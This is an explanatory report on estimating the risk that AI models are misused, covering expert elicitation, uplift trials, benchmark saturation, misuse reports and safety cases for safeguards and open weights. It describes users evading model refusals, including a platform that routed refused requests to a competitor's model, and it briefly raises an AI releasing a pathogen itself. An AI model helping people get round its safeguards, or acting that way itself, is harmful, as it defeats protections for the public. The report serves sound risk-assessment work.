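| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers mostly chose A, and this alone makes A look like the greater danger to a defender who sees only the totals.

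Brown and Cox argue that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know does not solve the problem, and may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't. They prefer to consider every set of attack probabilities consistent with the evidence and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across those sets.

Their examples prove that a careful, well-informed expert can still give a badly misleading probability, but not that we can do without a probability when a decision depends on the number of attempts. The committee also simplifies by assuming that attackers always maximise damage. According to HSToday's *Where Will They Strike Next?*, Bhashyam and Montibeller later objected that such models wrongly assume that terrorists have stable preferences and judge their chances objectively.

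### Which objections apply to AI misuse

Much of the older dispute was about where to put defences, which matters less here because a risk threshold can apply to the total probability across targets. If attackers switch targets, the probability for each one changes, but the total may hardly change.

Attackers can also switch between models, and in that case the objection fully applies. Anthropic describes a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developer set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

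In the earlier example, safeguards kept four of five groups from getting any help, which cut the model's contribution from 1 percentage point to 0.2. If two of those four groups get equally good help from another company's model, AI still adds 0.6 points to the world's risk. The developer's residual risk figure of 0.2 is correct for its own model, but the safeguards have reduced the world's risk by only 0.4 points, half of the 0.8-point reduction in the model's contribution.

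Attackers also choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Such an attacker might wait for a better model, so a year without attacks after a release is weak evidence that nobody wants to attack. Publishing an estimate could change behaviour, since a company that announces a large uplift for amateurs also advertises it to potential attackers. Better information can also deter attackers. If Brown and Cox's attacker can find out in advance whether A and B will work, there is a 28% chance that neither will, in which case no attack takes place.

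A developer can't remove these uncertainties, but it can calculate the risk for a range of possible numbers of attempts. If the evidence is consistent with either two or ten groups trying, the developer of the first imagined model can't claim to have met its limit.

### What developers' misuse reports count

AI developers can now watch people trying to misuse their tools, which gives them evidence that terrorism analysts did not have in 2006. The most detailed figures are for cyber misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified 13,873 actions using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. More than two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware or other tools, while only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside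 a victim's network.

These numbers are close to a frequency, but they lack a denominator. The 832 accounts are those that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify. They could be 80% of about 1,000 malicious accounts or 1% of about 83,000, and the data don't show which. The study also omits the number of accounts Anthropic screened, so nobody can calculate a rate per user.

The trend is also hard to interpret. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, and point to a rise in techniques used after breaking into a network. They also say that better detection may have contributed, and it could in principle explain the whole increase. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the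 riskier accounts relative to the others, the share would have risen by the same amount even if the attackers hadn't changed.

The risk rating runs from 0 to 100 and adds up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact. Guru and colleagues add the points because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who built a dangerous tool by accident, with no intent to use it. This scoring suits a team deciding which accounts to investigate, but the scores aren't probabilities and don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so an assessor can't put them into an estimate of risk.

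The number of accounts can be higher or lower than the number of people using them. Anthropic found one account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, and one Iranian attacker who used 16 organisation accounts. A Russia-based group developing drone software had nine accounts, eight of which it used only for ordinary freelance work.

There is much less evidence on biology. Anthropic's September 2026 report has five biological cases, including work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and on adapting bird flu to mammals. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It describes all the cases in the report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

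In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), David Stiefel concludes from the report that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. He is right about cybercrime and conventional weapons. On biological terrorism, the five cases show that scientists want these models for risky research and will evade restrictions to get them, but an assessor could reasonably count none of the five as an attempted attack.

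A developer also can't see what people do with other models. OpenAI and Google publish accounts of misuse too, but none of these companies can monitor an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help design a national surveillance system that then ran entirely on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't stop it. People whom safeguards push towards local models no longer appear in the data, so a fall in detected misuse could mean that fewer people are trying or that more have switched.

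### Developers and governments each hold part of the evidence

A developer sees what people type but often knows little about who they are. Anthropic watched a group in Yemen use Claude to write guidance software for rockets and return within hours of a failed test firing to ask what had gone wrong, but it had only a limited view of the wider programme. In the Russian case, it couldn't verify the group's claims of state funding. Governments can more easily find out about money, purchases and who belongs to a group, and governments and UN panels have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes, partly by examining recovered hardware. But they don't have the chat logs, so they can't tell how many of the people they are watching use a particular model.

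The logs are divided between companies. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attacker who used both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies, so each company's records could contain only part of the operation. Developers can't simply copy a government's method for the rest of the estimate, because the literature on terrorism risk is strong on theory but offers much less insight into how risk models work in practice, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*.

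Pooling the evidence would do more than add two counts together. Suppose a government knows of six groups interested in a biological attack, a developer has found four, and two groups are on both lists. Together they know of eight. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, with a method called capture–recapture:

$$N \approx \frac{6 \times 4}{2} = 12$$

This suggests that four more groups are on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list makes a group no more or less likely to be on the other. That assumption fails, and the estimate is too low, if the developer tips off the government, which increases the overlap, or if careful groups stay off both lists. Because the counts are so small, finding one match instead of two would double the estimated total from 12 groups to 24.

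## Turning capability results into changes in probability

Even a perfect count of the groups that will try supplies only part of the estimate. The developer also needs each group's chance of success without the model and with it, which in the running example are 0.1% and 0.3%. One way to arrive at such figures is to divide the attack into steps and estimate the chance that a group completes each one after completing those before it. These figures are invented:

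| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 10% | 20% |
| Second step | 20% | 30% |
| Third step | 25% | 25% |
| Fourth step | 20% | 20% |
| Whole attack | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The last row is the product of the four above it. The model doubles the chance of success at the first step, raises it by half at the second, and makes no difference to the others.

Nobody measures these percentages directly. A developer usually starts with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It might learn, for example, that its model answers 60% of a set of hard biology questions correctly. Getting from that score to a percentage in the right-hand column takes three inferences.

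### From a test score to an attack

The first inference is from a model's test score to how much it helps a person. It assumes that the model does as well on the person's real problem as on the test, and that the person can get the answer out of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many of the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

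The next inference is that help with a task will lead to success at it, which assumes that good advice was what the person lacked. That may be true of writing a program, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

The last inference, from single tasks to the whole attack, assumes that the list of steps is complete. If the table omits a fifth step that half of all groups fail with or without the model, both totals halve. The model still triples a group's chance of success, but it adds 0.1 percentage points per group instead of 0.2, and a risk threshold applies to that increase in percentage points. The inference also assumes that the average gain on a step holds for the groups that reach it. Groups that have passed two hard steps are probably more skilled than average and may need less help with the third.

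Mistakes can also make the estimate too low. Someone who connects a model to good software tools may get better results from it than it achieved on the benchmark.

The word "uplift" makes it easy to skip these inferences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some researchers use it for any improvement in human performance and others for one that creates or amplifies risk. The paper recommends naming the system, outcome, population and comparison instead. "The model raised undergraduates' scores on a written test by 20%, compared with internet access" is harder to mistake for a 20% rise in the risk of an attack.

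Anthropic acknowledges the gap in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It writes that how much measured uplift adds to real-world risk depends on hands-on laboratory knowledge, practical constraints and the difficulty of acquiring materials, all of which "remain difficult to quantify".

### A pilot that turned Cybench results into a probability

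In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to infer risk from benchmark results. Their pilot, run mainly from SaferAI, concerned a criminal group that breaks into a large US company through targeted phishing emails, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals or extorts money. The researchers used a risk model, which breaks the harm from such an attack into factors that experts can estimate separately. This one had six factors, and the pilot covered only one of them, the chance that a group already past the phishing stage succeeds in developing and deploying its malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% for a group without the help of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

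The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Each task comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it, which gives a rough scale of difficulty. The researchers picked five tasks, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if this were the hardest task their LLM could solve. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task to read about it, write down a probability, discuss their estimates and revise them.

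Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers then dropped two who had misunderstood the question. That left five people, whose final answers were:

| Fastest human time for the hardest task the LLM can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
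| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Group B thought such a model would make successful attacks about one and a half times as common, and group A thought nearly three times. No single expert's answer for the hardest task falls between 40% and 65%, and only averaging the two groups gives a figure in that range.

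The two groups had the same facts about the model but disagreed about the first inference to draw from them. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an LLM well.

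Some of the gap may come from the discussions. On the four-hour task, group A's answers were 55%, 40% and 60% before talking and 60%, 55% and 60% after. Group B's answers hardly changed, so the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. With only five people, we can't know whether the split would have been different if they had been grouped differently.

The experts also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the LLM could solve the task every time or only once, none of which was specified in the scenario. Some found the human times misleading, because a tedious task can take hours without being hard. Three of the five gave a figure for the two-hour task that was no higher than their figure for the 42-minute one. Several participants also felt pushed to raise their answer each time, since the tasks came in order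 of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues' main conclusion is that more competition-style tasks won't settle the disagreement. They would prefer tests that resemble the steps in the risk model, and trials that measure what people achieve with an LLM. SaferAI kept the basic procedure when it later modelled the risk from cyberattacks in more detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes experts estimating dozens of factors, each at five levels of capability, over more than one afternoon.

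### What happens when every model gets full marks

At the time of the pilot, the best models could reliably solve most of the tasks that had taken the fastest humans up to about half an hour. Within about a year, models had reached the top of the scale. On the 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic uses, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96%, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in 100%. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about its strongest models.

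A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. The pilot's mapping then assigns the same range, 40% to 65%, to a model that only just solves the hardest tasks and to one that could run an entire intrusion alone. The experts also disagreed most about this part of the scale. The 25% starting point assumed the corporate defences of early 2025, which AI may since have improved.

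Saturation is more of a problem for frontier models than for others. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Cybench results for four open-weight models, which solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of the tasks with ten tries at each. For models like these, the mapping from scores to changes in probability still separates weak from strong. However, the highest scorer, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the task, so its score may understate its ability.

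Going by published scores, other benchmarks have more room for improvement. BountyBench uses 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and it scores detecting, exploiting and patching flaws separately. *BountyBench* (2025) reports that, with up to three attempts, the best agents detected 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% of those they were told about, and patched 90%. Separate scores suit a risk model because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different steps, and patching helps the defender. An average of the three would hide that detection was the obstacle. But the scores are for 2025 models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and results for 2026 models don't appear to be public. The online record in Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* lists ten agents and has results for only 28% of the possible pairings of agent and task. To use BountyBench for a current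 model, an assessor would have to run it again.

Results on newer tests are mixed. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym. On ExploitGym, it scored 25 with two hours per task and 35 with six. The ExploitGym results show that a score depends on how much time the tester allows, so a risk estimate has to include assumptions about the attacker's patience and budget.

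Equal scores are hard to interpret when they are close to a test's maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview have pointed to GPT-5.5, which matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks. The two models may be equally capable, or the tests may be too easy to reveal a difference.

A saturated test may still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts of correctly solved tasks contain signs of a model's capability that the score doesn't capture. Those signs could help rank models, but they don't supply a probability. Switching to a harder benchmark doesn't supply one either, because the experts' answers were about particular Cybench tasks, and someone has to ask them again about the new ones.

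In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the AI security-testing company Armadin, claims that his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He says the field is still "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He sells such testing, so he has a reason to criticize the free alternatives. Still, the tests he wants would cover longer attacks and record their cost, which would remove some of the guesswork that divided Murray's experts.

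### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial can replace the first two inferences with a measurement. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

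The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). If just two more people in the LLM group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The pooled results suggest that an LLM makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the analysis and its assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true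 value lies in that range.

That figure is an average across tasks, and LLMs help more with some tasks than with others, so it is a poor guide to a sequence in which the hardest task stops most people. Compounding 1.42 over three tasks would multiply the chance of finishing all three by about 2.9, but in the same analysis the gain for the three central tasks together was only 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35).

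The trial also shows where LLMs were less helpful. Participants could get step-by-step instructions for cell culture from them, but the models often made mistakes in another task that required analysing genetic sequences and choosing materials. The LLM group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

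Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and the models' high benchmark scores. Benchmarks may overstate how useful a model is to a novice, or the novices may have used the models badly. The novices had four hours of training, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image. But people who used the LLMs more did no better at cell culture, which counts against the second explanation. The researchers don't claim to know how much each explanation contributes.

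### Why the trial cannot rule out a doubling

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a large effect, so its headline result, a success rate of 5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% without, isn't proof that LLMs don't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

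A trial's power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To detect a rise from *p*₀ to *p*₁ with 80% power, using the usual two-sided 5% test, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

people. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.0616+0.1146)}{0.066^2} \approx 317$$

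per group, about four times as many as took part. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and is what Hong and colleagues used, would still need about 250. By their own calculation, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%. It would miss an effect of that size nearly two times out of three.

The trial was weak because the tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers and the forecasters they surveyed had expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large.

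This uncertainty can determine whether a model stays within a risk threshold. In the first version of the running example, five groups a year use the model, each starts with a 0.1% chance of success, and the limit on added risk is half a percentage point. If the whole attack were like the three central laboratory tasks, multiplying each group's chance by the estimate of 1.32 would add 0.16 points, well within the limit. Multiplying it by 2.35, the top of the interval, would add 0.68 points and exceed the limit. At the bottom of the interval, the model would slightly reduce the risk by misleading the people who rely on it.

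The attack would differ from the laboratory tasks. The trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, did not require participants to acquire materials, and had them do the tasks separately rather than complete one project from start to finish. It therefore does not test the third inference. It also tested novices, so it provides little evidence about people with some training, who can spot a wrong answer and may gain more.

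The trial provides some evidence against very large effects. A fivefold gain per task looks unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but drawing the same conclusion about later models would require new evidence.

### Trials with 2026 models

As of October 2026, there seem to be no reported results from laboratory trials in which novices used 2026 models. The newer evidence comes mostly from written plans and protocols.

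To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biology PhDs to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Every plan had critical shortcomings, whether it came from a participant or from the model working alone with software tools, while experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, reports that in a separate trial on a protocol for a difficult but published virus, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

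That is a third fewer errors, but the effect on the chance of success could be large or small. If we treat the averages as exact counts and assume that a protocol works only if its user finds and fixes every critical error, the effect depends on how often users fix errors. If they have a 50% chance of fixing each one, the protocol's chance of working rises from about 1% to 5%, almost fivefold. If they have a 90% chance, it rises from 50% to 64%, a factor of less than 1.3. The trial doesn't measure how often people fix their errors, but a laboratory study would.

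Larger trials are possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared a pre-release frontier model against internet access across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. It invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams" of non-experts. If those teams were split evenly across the four topics and three experimental groups, there would be about 44 in each group for each topic. That can be enough if half of them succeed at the task, but it is far too few if only one in 15 does.

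### Safeguards and residual risk

All these results describe what people can do with a model that answers them. To estimate residual risk, the assessor also has to estimate how often a safeguarded model will answer. Murray and colleagues make this explicit by splitting their malware factor into the chance that criminals get access to the model's abilities and their chance of success once they have it. The pilot covered only the chance of success given access.

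The five experts' average for a model that solves the hardest tasks was 58%. If safeguards stop four groups in five from getting any help, the average chance of success becomes

$$0.2 \times 58\% + 0.8 \times 25\% \approx 32\%$$

and the model adds about 7 percentage points instead of 33. It also matters which version of the model a trial used. Hong and colleagues switched the safety classifiers off, so an assessor can apply a separate factor for safeguards to their result. If the participants had used a version that refused dangerous requests, applying that factor would count the refusals twice.

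Developers now depend on this factor more than they used to. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds. An inability case is an argument that the model isn't capable of the harm. Once a model is capable of it, the developer needs a control case, an argument that safeguards keep the harm unlikely. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, so it applied strong safeguards and judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible", without giving a number. It released a later model in two configurations because the model was so capable. One of them, Claude Fable 5, is for general use.

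*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might calculate a model's effect on expected harm. It treats safeguards as adding to the time that misuse takes. Testers try to get a safeguarded model to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes them. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harmful project each year, how long such people are willing to spend on it, and how the chance of success grows with time. The result is the expected harm with the safeguarded model minus the expected harm with no model.

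Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that a harmful project takes 12 months without AI and 6 with an unrestricted model. Getting past a model's safeguards adds 4 months, so the project takes 10 with a safeguarded model. Of every 100 people who start, 40 would persist for at least 6 months, 15 for at least 10 and 10 for at least 12. So 10 people finish without AI, 40 with the unrestricted model and 15 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards reduce the number of extra people who finish because of the model from 30 to 5, even though anyone patient enough can still get past them.

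Only the testers' time is measured, and experts supply the other inputs. The method also assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, although a capable model may encourage people who would otherwise not have tried. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false. To compensate, they choose each one to overstate the risk, but they warn that overstating it too much would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

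The estimate also has to change after release, when far more people start looking for weaknesses than any company could hire. Clymer and colleagues therefore want companies to keep testing for as long as the model is available, and to commit to fixing problems or restricting access within a month. In one of their simulations, the safeguards suddenly stop working, but the yearly risk doesn't cross the limit until three months later, because a harmful project takes time to complete. A month is soon enough in that case, but would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

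### Open weights

Clymer and colleagues' argument covers only models that stay on the developer's servers. People who download an open-weight model can alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can't ban these users, improve the safeguards on their copies or withdraw the model. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, safeguards on open models are unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse.

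In the malware calculation, the share of groups with access then rises from 20% towards 100%, and the average chance of success from 32% towards 58%. Some groups will lack the hardware or the skill, so the share may stay below 100%, but the developer has little control over it. The developer also cannot correct a mistake within a month. If better tools or ways of using the model appear a year later, they make every copy already downloaded more capable.

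A developer of an open model therefore has to rely mainly on an inability case, and the low Cybench scores of the four downloadable models are the kind of evidence it needs. It could also argue, as Clymer and colleagues allow, that open models strengthen society's defences enough to offset the misuse, for instance by helping people find and fix software flaws. It would then need to estimate separately how much the defences improve, and how soon.

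An open release also makes the safeguards on closed models of similar ability less effective, because the groups they block can switch to the open model. If all four blocked groups switch, the average chance of success returns to 58%.

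## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

The malware calculation depends on two numbers, 25% and 58%, that both came from asking people what they thought. Most inputs to a misuse estimate come from people's judgment in the same way, because there is so much that data from past attacks and laboratory trials don't cover. An assessor who doesn't ask experts still has to estimate the missing numbers, probably alone.

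Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and uncertainty ranges from people. The organiser decides whom to ask, how to put the question and how to combine the answers. Any of these decisions can change the estimate enough to put a model on the other side of a risk threshold.

### Choosing the people and the questions

A virologist can judge how hard a laboratory step is but may know little about how many people want to kill strangers, while an intelligence analyst may know more about that but nothing about viruses. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions and practice in turning vague evidence into a number, but their record comes mostly from short-run questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks because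 forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right, and short-run substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The organiser can ask one overall question, such as the probability of a catastrophic attack next year, or ask about each factor and multiply the answers. Separate questions let people answer the part they understand, and the answers show where the panel disagrees. But the errors multiply too, so a panel that overestimates the probability of each step in a four-step attack by 50% will get an overall estimate about five times too high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Asking both ways provides a check, because a large gap between the two overall estimates means that somebody has left out a route to harm or misjudged a factor.

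A conditional question asks what the risk would be if something else were true, such as models being able to pass a certain test. This suits capability thresholds, because a developer can later check whether its model passes. However, the answer reflects more than the effect of that one ability. If models pass a hard virology test early, other kinds of AI have probably advanced quickly too, and an expert who thinks this through will also count the danger from those advances. To get closer to marginal risk, the organiser has to ask the expert to suppose that only this model has changed.

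### One panel, three averages

Suppose five people estimate the yearly probability that a model causes a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 10%. The limit is 0.5%, as before.

| Way of pooling | Result | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 0.4% | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean (the sum divided by five) | 2.3% | No |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 0.21% | Yes |

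One person's answer of 10% accounts for most of the arithmetic mean, which is 11 times the geometric mean. If that answer had been 20%, the arithmetic mean would have been 4.3%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest answer had been 0.00001%, the geometric mean would have dropped to 0.08%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. Raising the highest answer or lowering the lowest doesn't affect the median. That protects it from wild guesses, but it would also stay at 0.4% if the person who said 10% were the only one with good evidence.

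The arithmetic mean is the right choice if the organiser believes one of the five estimates is correct but has no idea which, because there is then a one-in-five chance that the risk is 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if everyone is estimating the same quantity and errs by some factor, because one person's tenfold overestimate then cancels another's tenfold underestimate. Some forecasters take the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities, which makes almost no difference for rare events. The organiser should choose the method before the answers arrive, because afterwards they could pick whichever average gives the result they want.

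Expert panels disagree widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

### The 2025 study of epidemic risk

The most relevant survey on biological misuse comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if LLMs reached various levels of ability.

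The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an LLM could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Estimates rose by a similar amount for several other abilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

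Most participants expected no model to match the top team until after 2030. The researchers and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, so the condition was met before the study came out.

It is tempting to conclude that the experts' estimate is now 1.5%. Whether it should be depends on what they believed at the start. If *c* is the chance that the condition holds, one person's answers should satisfy

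$$P(\text{epidemic}) = c \times P(\text{epidemic if met}) + (1-c) \times P(\text{epidemic if not met})$$

Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if the condition is met can't consistently think the condition more than 20% likely, because 0.2 × 1.5% accounts for all of the 0.3%. If they think it 10% likely, their estimate of the risk if it isn't met must be about 0.17%. If they learn that the condition is met, they should raise their overall estimate to 1.5%, though they might instead decide that the test was easier than they had assumed and that passing it means less.

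A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates after o3 matched the virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put nearly the same question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and the median was still 0.3%. The panel was different, some of its members may not have known about o3's result, and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the survey is a reason not to assume that a conditional forecast shows what people will believe once the condition is met.

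Respondents to the same survey disagreed widely. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. The survey also counted accidents, such as a laboratory leak, as "human-caused", so the median of 0.3% covers more than misuse. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a trial in which LLMs made novices five times as likely to complete the core laboratory tasks, the median rose only to 0.7%. Most of them evidently thought that novices' laboratory skill accounts for only part of the danger.

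The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% needs care for another reason. It is the difference between two medians, which can be far from the increase that a typical expert expects. Take three invented experts:

| | Risk now | Risk if the condition is met | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| Second | 0.3% | 3% | 2.7 points |
| Third | 2% | 2.1% | 0.1 points |
| Median | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.1 points |

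The median rises by 1.8 percentage points, although two of the three experts expect an increase of only 0.1 points. A risk threshold limits the increase, so the organiser should calculate each person's increase first and then pool the increases.

Williams and colleagues also asked about protective measures. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if frontier models had closed weights and safeguards against attempts to get round their refusals, and if major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the measures remove about nine-tenths of the increase. Some of the drop may be unrelated to AI, because screening would also stop people who never used a model. The 0.4% also depends on the experts' forecast of how well the measures would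 work, and the same experts had just underestimated how fast models would improve.

### The 2022 tournament

Three years earlier, the same institute had tested whether argument would bring experts' and superforecasters' forecasts closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few of them changed their minds. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction.

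The gap was wider for engineered pathogens. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams and the institute, the median biological-risk expert gave a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 0.8% and 0.01%. Only seven of those experts completed the final survey.

Yet when the organisers asked about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, the two groups' answers were fairly close. The experts even expected fewer biological attacks with 100,000 or more deaths than the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with those for the separate routes, or that the experts were thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself. The inconsistency would have gone unnoticed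 if the organisers had asked only the overall question.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate on these questions. Accuracy also had no consistent relation to a person's views on long-term risk, so it does little to help readers choose between the 3% and 0.8% estimates.

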